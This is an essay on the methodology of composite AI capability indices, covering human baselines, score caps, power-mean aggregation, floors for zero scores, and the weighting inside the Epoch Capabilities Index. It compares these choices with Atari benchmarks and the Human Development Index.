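Suppose P's software score of 0.9 in the invented economy is relative to a skilled programmer. Relative to a beginner who is half as productive, P scores 1.8. The table changes the human standard only for software, uses headcount weights, and doesn't cap scores.

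| Human standard in software | P's index | Q's index |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner, half as productive | 53.5% | 56.5% |
| Skilled programmer | 44.5% | 50.5% |
| Top expert, twice as productive | 40.0% | 47.5% |

With a 50% threshold, both systems pass when measured against the beginner and fail when measured against the expert, although software employs only a tenth of the workers.

If the baseline is the best attempt, it also depends on how many people are in the sample. At least two experts try each *TasteVal* task. If experts' results follow a bell curve, the better of two will on average be 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten will be 1.54 above. Hiring more experts could therefore make an AI look worse. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, sensibly asks developers to state how many people took part, what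 qualifications they had and how the developers recruited them.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 puzzle games without instructions, shows why it matters whether an AI is compared with the median human or a better one. To score each level, the benchmark divides the reference player's number of actions by the AI's and squares the result. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The Decoder reported that, at launch, the reference player was the second-best of ten first-time players and the leading models scored below 1%.

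The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, later switched from the second-best player to the median player, partly because a lucky early choice could decide the second-best result. The foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this and a change to the cap raised scores by only half a point. The effect would have been larger for a stronger AI. If the second-best player needs 10 actions, the median player 14 and the AI 20, the switch raises the AI's score from 25% to 49%.

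This median covers only the players who completed the level. In the 25 games whose results are public, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. An AI has to finish every level of a game to get 100%, so a full score represents performance well above the middle of the sample.

### Scores above the human standard

Raising P's software score from 0.9 to 1.8 lifts its headcount index from 44.5% to 53.5%, because software has a tenth of the weight. P needs a software score of 1.45 to pass. If the builder caps every score at 1, P gets 45.5% and fails, however good it becomes at software.

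The cap is right if the index is meant to measure the share of work an AI can do. P can write as much software as 18 beginners, but the output of the extra eight doesn't treat patients or repair boilers. Without a cap, the index comes closer to measuring how much P could produce in total, and 53.5% might be a fair figure for that if somebody wants the extra software.

Hendrycks and colleagues cap each of their ten domains at 10%, which suits a definition based on the versatility of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 scores 57% in total, with the full 10% in mathematics and 0% in long-term memory storage. Without the cap, a mathematics score of three times the human standard would raise the total to 77%, even with memory storage still at zero.

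ARC Prize noticed in its own results that, with a cap at exactly 1, a player who easily beat the human standard on every level but one still finished below 100%, because the good levels couldn't make up for the bad one. So it raised the cap on each level to 115%. With the same cap, P's index would be 47%.

On LessWrong, momom2 complained that the ARC-AGI-3 formula is close to a yes-or-no measure and prevents anyone from measuring superhuman performance. The second complaint has held up better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Using half as many actions as the human standard would score 400% under the squared formula, but the cap limits it to 115%. On the first complaint, intermediate scores do occur. When Astra had to rely on its own notes between moves,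 it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on its reasoning setting. With software that preserved its earlier reasoning, its best score was 99.9%.

### What happened with Atari scores

Researchers had already spent years on these problems with Atari games, where a good score might be 20 points in one game and many thousands in another. *The Arcade Learning Environment* tried dividing each score by a random player's score. Random play scores almost nothing in Freeway, so learning systems that got 10 to 20 points there had rescaled scores in the thousands. The choice of average also mattered. With another set of baselines, a method called LSH had a much higher mean score than its rivals, entirely because of one game, Zaxxon, and lost that advantage on the median.

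Researchers settled on a scale with random play at 0% and a human player at 100%. On this scale, the Rainbow system had a mean of about 800% and a median of about 200%. But the human player was more or less a beginner, as Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) pointed out in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*. With human world records as 100%, Rainbow's mean was 24% and its median 4%, and it beat the record in two of 58 games.

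Toromanoff and colleagues also found that time limits distorted the scale. In easy games such as Atlantis, where a system never dies, it scores about six times as much in 30 minutes as in five.

Then came a case where the mean and the median agreed and were both misleading about breadth. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, compared their new system with MuZero, an earlier one, on 57 games:

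| Measure | MuZero | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5,662% | 4,766% |
| Median | 2,382% | 1,933% |
| Mean with each game capped at 100% | 89.9% | 100% |
| Games above the human standard | 51 | 57 |

MuZero scored 27,469% in Beam Rider and about as well as a random player in Venture. Its Beam Rider score would give it a mean of 482% even if it scored zero in the other 56 games. Perfect play in Skiing would score only 108%, so Skiing could never have that much influence. An uncapped mean therefore gives most of its effective weight to games where an AI can beat the human by a huge margin.

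The mean and median can also rank systems differently. Agent57 had a higher mean score than R2D2 (4,766% to 4,622%) but a slightly lower median (1,933% to 1,936%), although Badia and colleagues write that Agent57 was ahead on both.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that scores of zero in nearly half the games leave the median unchanged. A developer can also raise the median by tuning a system for the few games with scores near the middle, according to *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021).

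Agarwal and colleagues recommend two replacements. The interquartile mean drops the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest. The optimality gap is the average shortfall from a target such as the human standard, so it ignores anything above that target. The optimality gap is more useful for a claim of general capability, because the interquartile mean can drop the games a system fails at.

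### Ratios and the choice of baseline

Suppose one system takes 10 minutes for a first task and 40 for a second, and another takes 20 minutes for each. Relative to the first system, the second takes twice as long on one task and half as long on the other. The arithmetic mean of these ratios is 1.25, so the second system seems 25% slower. But the first system seems 25% slower if the second is used as the baseline.

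Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, argued that results like these call for the geometric mean. It gives 1 in both directions, because the baseline cancels out. For results x, baselines r and weights w that sum to one,

Π (x ÷ r)ʷ = Π xʷ ÷ Π rʷ.

The last term is the same for every system. Halving the human standard in software, for example, would multiply both P's and Q's geometric index by 2 to the power of 0.1, or about 1.07. The comparison between them would stay the same, but either could cross a fixed threshold. The choice of humans can therefore affect whether a system counts as generally capable, but not which system scores higher.

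The geometric mean needs positive numbers with a true zero, which head-to-head ratings don't have, and it also penalizes uneven systems. Rescaling is sometimes unnecessary. Both results above are in minutes, so anyone who needs both tasks done once can add them. The first system takes 50 minutes in total and the second takes 40, a difference the geometric mean doesn't show.

### Order and distance

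All these methods except ranking assume that equal differences in score are equal differences in capability. A scale with this property is called an *interval scale*. Celsius is an example, because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30. An *ordinal scale* only puts things in order, like places in a race.

Benchmark scores may rank systems without measuring how far apart they are. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but it doesn't follow that the first is 50% better. Ranking the students only requires the test to be related to mathematical ability, while measuring the gap between them requires scores to rise in step with ability all the way up the scale, and there is usually no way to check that.

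Statistical methods don't remove the problem. A head-to-head rating can measure the odds of winning a comparison on an interval scale, but those odds aren't the same as capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index derives the distances between its scores from an assumed curve.

METR's time horizons have real units and a true zero. They measure how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time. METR estimated 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If capability is proportional to minutes, the step between these two models was bigger than all the progress in AI before it. The same step was 1.3 doublings, so if every doubling counts equally, it was about as big as going from 4 minutes to 10. Doublings seem to measure ability more plausibly, because the time people need tends to grow exponentially with a task's difficulty. But an employer who pays by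 the hour might reasonably prefer minutes.

The choice of scale can change whether a system passes. If we square all of P's and Q's scores, as ARC-AGI-3 squares its ratios, the order within every job group stays the same and the human standard is still 1. But weighted by headcount, P is now ahead, with 29.6% to Q's 26.2%. A system that scored 0.5 at everything would now have 25%, so the equivalent of the old threshold is 25%, and P, which failed before, now passes.

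| Claim | What the scores must measure |
|---|---|
| Q is better than P at care work | Order |
| The new P is better than the old P at every job | Order |
| P matches people in jobs that employ most workers | Order, relative to people in each job |
| P's average is above 50% | Distances, comparable between jobs |
| AI progress is speeding up | Distances |
| P has become 13% more capable | Distances and a true zero |

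The third claim is the most useful for readers who doubt the distances. If skilled workers are the standard, neither P nor Q reaches 1 in any job group, so both get 0%. If beginners are the standard in software, both get 10%, whether P scores 1.8 or 18. The method still needs weights for the jobs, and it counts 0.99 as a failure, so a system could improve for years without any change in its index.

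## Deciding how far strengths may offset weaknesses

Once the scores are on a common scale, the builder has to choose a formula to combine them. The best-known percentage score for AGI uses an arithmetic mean with equal weights, in which a point gained in a system's best subject makes up for a point lost in its worst. A system can therefore get a respectable total while being unable to do something that every adult can do.

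### Ten domains at 10% each

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They measure it using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed over a century of analyzing test results. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning and visual processing, and divides those into narrower ones. One standard version has 16 broad abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and formed ten domains from the rest.

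Each domain is worth up to 10 points, and 100 points means AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to prioritize breadth, and they acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* considers it a strength that the domains come from an existing theory, because nobody can quietly drop one after seeing how a system performs. But Hendrycks and colleagues chose the tests and the 10% weights themselves.

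| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

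Some accounts put GPT-5's score at 58%, including *New AGI Definition and Senate Bill Would Establish Liability for AI Harms*, the Center for AI Safety newsletter that announced the definition. The extra point was probably in working memory.

These 2025 results are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues publish scores for their definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with the tests researchers have proposed for general intelligence and found that nobody had directly evaluated the model on some of the abilities involved.

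GPT-5 scored zero on storing new information, such as remembering tomorrow what a user said today. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90% and a zero here would have a kind of amnesia that severely limits what it can do. They compare intelligence to an engine held back by its weakest part, and they recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total. That is good advice, but the total is much easier to quote on its own.

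### From the average to the weakest score

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a general intelligence must be reasonably good at everything essential, and that an arithmetic mean can't tell whether it is. Fourati replaces it with a family of averages called *power means*. With weights w and scores s, a power mean is

index = (Σ w × sᵖ)^(1/p).

The exponent p controls how far high scores can offset low ones. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average reciprocal score. As p falls toward minus infinity, the index approaches the lowest score. For two equally weighted scores of 0.9 and 0.1, these four rules give 0.5, 0.3, 0.18 and 0.1.

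In the invented economy, with each of the five job groups weighted at 20%, the rule decides which system looks more capable:

| Rule | p | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Halfway to geometric | 0.5 | 50.2% | 51.7% |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 29.2% | 50.8% |
| Lowest score | −∞ | 10.0% | 40.0% |

P ranks above Q only when p is above about 0.62, and it passes a 50% threshold only when p is above about 0.48. Q's scores are close together, so its index hardly changes until the aggregation rule becomes extreme.

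The exponent p determines how much a gain in a weak area counts relative to the same gain in a strong one. P scores 0.9 in software and 0.1 in trades and transport, a ratio of 9. With equal weights, a small gain in trades and transport therefore counts 9^(1 − p) times as much as the same gain in software. The two gains count equally under the arithmetic mean (p = 1), while the gain in trades and transport counts 9 times as much under the geometric mean (p = 0) and 81 times as much under the harmonic mean (p = −1).

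Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean doesn't remove the problem of choosing weights. P's index falls by 12 or 13 points with each set of weights, to 52% by task count, 38% by wage bill and 32% by headcount. P still passes by task count and fails by the other two. Q's index by headcount falls from 50.5% to 49.8%, so neither system passes by headcount.

Fourati averages the index over all values of p from −1 to 1 rather than choosing one. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. Fourati considers the average the most stable single summary, because the strict rules reduce real progress to almost nothing and the lenient ones hide serious gaps.

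But the choice of range matters as much as the choice of p. For GPT-5, the average is about 46% over positive values of p and about 1% over negative ones, and 24% is the midpoint. Someone who considered only values from 0 to 1 would report that GPT-5 was nearly halfway to AGI.

Fourati bases the case for a strict rule partly on two findings from psychology. People who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others, and limits on working memory or processing speed can hold back a child's reasoning. The first finding is weak support, since two abilities can go together without either depending on the other. The second is more relevant, but it is about children. GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage and still got full marks in mathematics, so the lack of storage can't have held back its mathematics, at least on short problems, though it could easily hold back a research project that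 takes months.

Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, where two versions scored about 18% and 10%. GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a different reasoning benchmark. These matches are very weak evidence for the formula, because a benchmark's percentages depend on how hard its creators made it. GPT-5.1, a later version, scored 17.6% on ARC-AGI-2 and 88.1% on a set of science questions, so one could match almost any total by choosing a suitable benchmark.

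### What one zero does

A geometric mean multiplies the scores, so a single zero makes the whole index zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces every zero with a floor of one-millionth. GPT-5's result then depends heavily on the floor chosen.

Fourati's published figures match a working memory score of 5 points instead of 4, so the calculations here use 5. GPT-5's nine other scores, written as fractions, multiply to

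0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.009072.

The geometric mean is the tenth root of this product times the floor. With floors of one in a million and 1%, it is

(0.009072 × 0.000001)^(1/10) = 0.157

(0.009072 × 0.01)^(1/10) = 0.394.

| Floor | GPT-5's geometric mean | GPT-5's average over p from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 16% | 24% |
| 1% | 39% | 36% |
| 10% | 50% | 49% |

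Each tenfold cut in the floor lowers the geometric mean by about a fifth, and no particular floor is a natural choice. The effect of a given floor also depends on the scale of the scores. Fourati defines scores as running from 0 to 100, and on that scale a floor of 0.000001 would give GPT-5 10%. The published 16% requires scores from 0 to 1.

Fourati describes the floor, one in a million, as the smallest competence a test could detect. A test would need millions of questions to distinguish that success rate from zero, and human memory tests are far shorter. A floor of 1% is closer to what a real test could detect, and using it raises Fourati's headline figure by half.

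The low floor also produces odd incentives. If a developer raised GPT-5's memory storage score to 1% but cut its mathematics score by nine tenths, its geometric mean would nearly double, from 16% to 31%. A system with zero in memory storage and perfect scores in the other nine domains would get only 25%.

Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. Its arithmetic mean would rise from 58% to 61%, its geometric mean from 16% to 55%, and its average over p from 24% to 55%. Fourati takes this as a sign that modest improvements in the weakest abilities can bring disproportionate gains. But more than half of the rise in the geometric mean comes from the first percentage point of memory storage, and the size of that gain depends almost entirely on the floor.

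Measured progress between models is just as sensitive to the floor that replaces zero scores, of which GPT-4 has four. With Fourati's floor, GPT-5's geometric mean is almost 70 times GPT-4's, but with a 1% floor it is about four times GPT-4's.

The boundaries between domains can have an even larger effect. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* notes that the older theory treated the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as one ability. If we merge these two domains and average their scores, GPT-5 gets 20% for memory. No zero remains, so the geometric mean needs no floor, and over nine equally weighted domains it is 55%. The arithmetic mean rises only from 58% to 62%.

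Dividing the domains into their parts has the opposite effect. GPT-5's 7 points for reasoning include a zero for adapting to feedback. With Fourati's floor, a weighted geometric mean of the parts gives 19% for reasoning instead of 70%. Auditory processing drops from 60% to about 1%. Fourati concludes that even 24% is an upper bound on GPT-5's general competence. Using geometric means both within and between domains gives GPT-5 a total of about 1%. It seems more likely that the formula gives misleading scores when a test has many small parts, some of which a system is bound to fail, than that GPT-5's general competence is this low.

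Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, combines ten measures, such as planning and self-revision, in a weighted geometric mean, so a zero on any measure makes the index zero. Chojecki defines the two lowest levels partly by a zero for self-revision, so a simple script and an AI agent that can plan and use tools both score 0%. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) scores cognitive domains as 0, 0.5 or 1 and takes an arithmetic mean. With a scale that coarse, a geometric mean would often be zero.

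### Seventeen benchmarks without a zero

Fourati also tried the method on 17 benchmarks, using scores that Google DeepMind published for four models in 2025. None of the scores is zero, so the floor plays no part. Recalculating the averages from the individual scores gives:

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.9% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.2% | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5% | 42.3% |
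| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.2% | 36.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro ranks first either way, and Fourati gives it 67% on the average over p. Its lead over GPT-5.1 doubles under the geometric mean because it did better than the others on the hardest tests. This is the best evidence that a stricter rule can provide useful information, since it separates a model with broad gains from models whose averages depend on the easy tests.

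Second place depends on the choice of mean. GPT-5.1 leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 by arithmetic mean but trails it by geometric mean. This is mostly because of one test of reading computer screens, on which GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude 36.2%. Without that test, GPT-5.1 would lead by both means.

A weakness at reading screens matters to anyone who wants an AI to operate a computer, so there is a case for penalizing it. That reasoning doesn't apply to a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which GPT-5.1 scored 1.0% and Claude 1.6%. In a geometric mean, going from 1.0% to 1.6% counts as much as going from 50% to 80% on another test. Scores on a very hard test all start near zero, so tiny differences between them have a large effect on a geometric mean. A low score can mean that the system is weak or that the test is hard, and a geometric mean doesn't distinguish between the two.

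### What happened when the Human Development Index switched

The United Nations Development Programme had to make the same choice for its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, sets out the two formulas. Until 2010 the index was the arithmetic mean of the three components, each rescaled between a lower and an upper bound:

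old index = (life + schooling + income) ÷ 3.

Since then it has been the geometric mean:

new index = (life × schooling × income)^(1/3).

Ravallion (2012) explains in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* that the index's new formula was meant to stop treating its components as perfect substitutes. It seems reasonable that high incomes shouldn't make up for early deaths in a country, but Ravallion found that the new formula greatly reduced the weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones.

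This follows from the exchange rate between the components. In the new index, the value of a small gain in the life component, relative to the same gain in the income component, is the income score divided by the life score. If a country scores 0.5 for life and 0.01 for income, the gain in life counts a fiftieth as much as the gain in income. In the old index, the two gains would count equally.

The switch to a geometric mean lowered the value the index placed on longevity in all but eight of the 169 countries. Zimbabwe, the poorest country, was the extreme case. According to VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, the new formula valued an extra year of life expectancy there at $0.51 a year per person. A policy that raised annual income by 52 cents per person and cut life expectancy by a year would have raised Zimbabwe's score.

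A World Bank blog post attributes Zimbabwe's result to the lower bound for income, which it says is arguably too high. Zimbabwe's income was just above that bound, so its rescaled income was almost zero. GPT-5's memory score has the same effect. In both cases, a number someone chose for convenience determines how much the other components count.

The countries' rankings barely changed, with a rank correlation above 0.99 between the two formulas, but their scores did. NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) shows that the geometric mean alone considerably lowered the scores of countries that already scored low, many of them in sub-Saharan Africa. This would have had little effect on an index used only to rank countries, but it could have moved a country across a funding threshold. Rankings of AI systems are more likely to change with the formula, because the systems' profiles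 differ more in shape. Rich countries tend to do well on all three components, whereas P and Q are good at different things.

Ravallion proposed an alternative index with more moderate tradeoffs. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* agrees that the alternative's tradeoffs are more sensible but finds that the official index produces more sensible rankings. So the builder of an AI index should check that the final ranking looks right and also work out what the formula would let a developer sacrifice to gain one more point in the weakest domain.

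### When a weakness is a bottleneck

Economists have long used the power mean to describe production, with amounts of labor, machines or other inputs in place of scores. They call it the *constant elasticity of substitution* function. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which firms change the mix of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%, and it depends only on p:

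elasticity of substitution = 1 ÷ (1 − p).

The arithmetic mean has an infinite elasticity of substitution, so a gain in one score offsets a loss in another at a fixed rate. The elasticity is 1 for the geometric mean and one half for the harmonic mean. When the index equals the lowest score, the elasticity is zero, and higher scores elsewhere can't make up for the lowest one. With equal weights, P passes the 50% threshold only if the elasticity is above about 1.9.

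An elasticity below 1 creates a strict bottleneck. Suppose P's score in trades and transport stays at 0.1, and the builder doesn't cap its other scores. Its harmonic mean is 5 divided by the sum of the five reciprocals, and the reciprocal of 0.1 is already 10. The index therefore can't reach 50%, even if P becomes a thousand times as good as people at everything else. An index with an elasticity of 1 or more has no such limit. Restrepo's bottleneck work would limit growth in a similar way if computers never did it.

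The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 *O-ring theory* is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. One badly done task can ruin a whole product, so the theory multiplies the quality of the tasks instead of adding it. If a job has ten steps and an AI gets each right 97% of the time, independently, it completes the whole job correctly about 74% of the time.

Recent models show a gap of this kind even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related questions. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related questions.

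These arguments support a strict rule for tasks that depend on one another, as many tasks within a job do. If a system can do all of a pilot's work except landing, taking its lowest score gives it zero. That is the right score for an airline that wants the system to fly without a human pilot.

These arguments are much weaker when applied across different jobs. P can't fix a boiler, but that doesn't make the software it writes less useful, because someone else can fix the boiler. For a claim about the share of work an AI can do, it makes sense to use a strict rule for the tasks within each job and an arithmetic mean across jobs.

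Even then, someone has to judge whether each job's tasks can be shared. If P can do 16 of 20 office tasks and a colleague can take over the other four, 0.8 is a fair office score. But if an office worker has to do all 20 alone, P can't do the job, so its office score becomes zero and its equal-weight index falls from 56% to 40%.

The ten domains of the AGI score are abilities, and a single task often needs several of them. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of understanding a film, which takes hearing, sight and working memory. A strict rule is therefore more plausible here than for jobs. But nobody seems to have measured the elasticity between these abilities, so there is no evidence that p should be 0 or −1 rather than, say, 0.7. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, from Google DeepMind, says that empirical work is needed to find out how a weakness in one faculty affects real tasks.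 In the meantime, it reports a profile of ten faculties and looks at whether a system beats the median person on all of them, which is a lowest-score rule that needs no floor or exponent.

### When something else can fill the gap

The best argument for the arithmetic mean is that people can use an AI with tools that make up for its weaknesses. A person with a poor memory can keep a diary, and an AI with no lasting memory can save notes to a file and read them the next day. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on software that preserved its earlier reasoning between moves. An index that penalized the model for its poor memory without that software would have understated what people could do with it.

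Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create a brittle illusion of generality. Developers can put a whole project into a model's working memory, but this takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Search tools can correct some false recollections, but they don't give a system a memory of its own experience. These are good reasons to test workarounds on long tasks. If a workaround succeeds on those tasks, there seems to be little reason to still score the missing ability as zero.

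*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, partly because outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest. It acknowledges two drawbacks. A model's apparent intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if giving a person a calculator made them more intelligent. And if a system can look up historical events on the internet, a test of its memory for them measures its search skills instead. The human comparison group should at least have the same tools.

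Other AI systems can also fill a model's gaps. Chojecki thinks a coordinated group of agents is more likely to lead to AGI than any single model. Suppose a company has both P and Q and gives each job to whichever does it better. The pair scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7 on the five job groups. With equal weights, its arithmetic mean is 66% and its geometric mean is 63%, so the choice of rule changes the index by 3 points, compared with 13 for P alone. The pair passes a 50% threshold under both rules, whereas P alone fails under the geometric mean. A company deciding how much of its work to hand over can use the pair's scores, but a developer claiming that one model is generally capable can use only that model's scores.

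## Letting benchmark data set the weights

Weighting by headcount, wages or equal shares requires someone to decide what makes a piece of work count. An index builder can avoid that decision by taking the weights from benchmark results. A statistical fit finds the single scale that best explains the scores of many models on many tests, giving the most weight to the tests that separate the models clearly. The best-known index of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

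### From benchmark scores to one scale

The ECI gives each model one number, its capability C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D on the same scale, and a slope α. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D))).

This is the logistic curve, which is shaped like a flattened S. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope controls how quickly the score rises from there. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

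| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Nobody can observe capabilities, difficulties or slopes directly, so Epoch estimates all of them at once, which lets it compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose benchmarks X and Y both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scored 50% on X and 88% on Y, which puts it level with X's difficulty and 20 points above Y's. Model B, tested only on Y, scored 73%, which puts it 10 points above Y's difficulty and therefore 10 points below A. Model C, tested only on X, also scored 73%, so it is 10 points above A and 20 points above B.

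With real data the links conflict, so the fit finds the values that best explain all the scores together. It produces a range of plausible capabilities for each model, and Epoch reports the average of that range as the ECI. Epoch then shifts and stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. Both anchors are AI models, so no point on the scale represents human performance, and an ECI doesn't show what share of any job a model can do.

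Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. A model at 166 should score about 84% on WeirdML and 99% on ARC-AGI, according to the formula.

Astra's lead depends on which benchmarks count. Epoch also publishes versions of the index for single fields. Fable 5.1 leads the software engineering version by 167 to 164, and Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics. An index weighted 60% general ECI and 40% software ECI would have tied the two models.

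### The weights inside the fit

Epoch AI says in its answers to common questions that the index gives more weight to benchmarks that "carry the most signal". The formula shows roughly what that means.

Each benchmark, taken alone, suggests a capability for a model, namely the value of C at which the curve gives the score the model got. The fit combines these suggestions and relies more on the precise ones. A suggestion is precise if the curve is steep at that point and if models' scores stay close to the curve. The steepness is α × s × (1 − s), where s is the expected score, and Epoch assumes that the variance of scores around the curve is 4 × noise² × s × (1 − s), with a separate noise level for each benchmark. Dividing the variance by the square of the steepness gives the variance of the suggested capability, and the weight is one over that. So, for scores that aren't too close to 0% or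 100%,

weight is proportional to slope² × s × (1 − s) ÷ noise².

Suppose a model scores 72% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML. The ARC-AGI score suggests an ECI of 150, and the WeirdML score suggests 140. A plain average would be 145. But if the two benchmarks are equally noisy, ARC-AGI gets about 85% of the weight because its slope is steeper, and the combined value is about 148.5.

The weights also change with the model, so no single list of weights describes the index. For a model at 145.4, the difficulty of both benchmarks, ARC-AGI gets 87% of the weight. At 155 its share is about 77%, because the model is already close to the top of ARC-AGI and a test provides little information about a model that gets nearly everything right. Epoch also requires only four benchmark scores in the middle of the range, so two models next to each other in the ranking may have been scored on largely different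 benchmarks.

The noise term is the most questionable part, because it includes any scatter around the curve, whatever the cause. A benchmark can be noisy because it has few questions, in which case a low weight is sensible, or because it measures something the other benchmarks don't. The fit treats both cases alike, and doubling the noise cuts the weight to a quarter. If somebody added an excellent test of nursing, and models' results on it had little to do with their results in mathematics and coding, the index would give the nursing test less weight for that reason. A wage-bill or headcount index would not, because its weights depend on employment rather than on how benchmark results correlate.

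### Who chose them

The people who decide which benchmarks exist, and which models are tested on them, therefore strongly influence the weights. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and still hard enough to be informative. It leaves out tests that report head-to-head ratings, because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

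Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, think their selection of 38 benchmarks probably leaned toward mathematics and reasoning. They also acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two of similar difficulty roughly doubles its weight, much as splitting catalogue entries does in a task-count index. Four of the 13 benchmarks that Epoch now runs itself are versions or tiers of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, so a model with results on all four has in effect taken FrontierMath several times.

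Cybersecurity, at the other extreme, has a weight close to zero in the general index, though nobody ever argued that it should. The index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, and Epoch had to add 34 to build a version for that field.

AI developers also have some influence. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) traced 4,605 scores in Epoch's database to their sources. Epoch had produced 23%, independent leaderboards 34% and the models' own developers 26%, and the rest had no clear source. Developers can choose which results to publish. Epoch's own tests reduce that problem because Epoch reports the results whatever they are, but those tests produced less than a quarter of the scores.

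The choice of benchmarks has a moderate effect on measured progress. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year on the original scale. When they refitted the index 100 times, dropping benchmarks at random, 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. That range probably understates the uncertainty, because the full list leans toward mathematics and usually still does after random benchmarks are dropped.

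### When the weights cancel out

The choice of weights matters little when benchmark scores rise and fall together, because all reasonable weights then rank the models in nearly the same order. Zhu (2026) examined this in *One Capability or Many?*, using Artificial Analysis' leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. The data cover twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid or practical work: GDPval, a command-line test and two tests of customer service with tools. The other eight mostly test knowledge, scientific reasoning and coding. Among the 96 configurations with all twelve scores, the average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79.

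To see what that implies, put every benchmark on a scale with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and suppose that every pair has the same correlation, r. The index is the plain average of n benchmarks. One benchmark has a covariance of 1 with itself and r with each of the others, so its covariance with the index is

(1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n.

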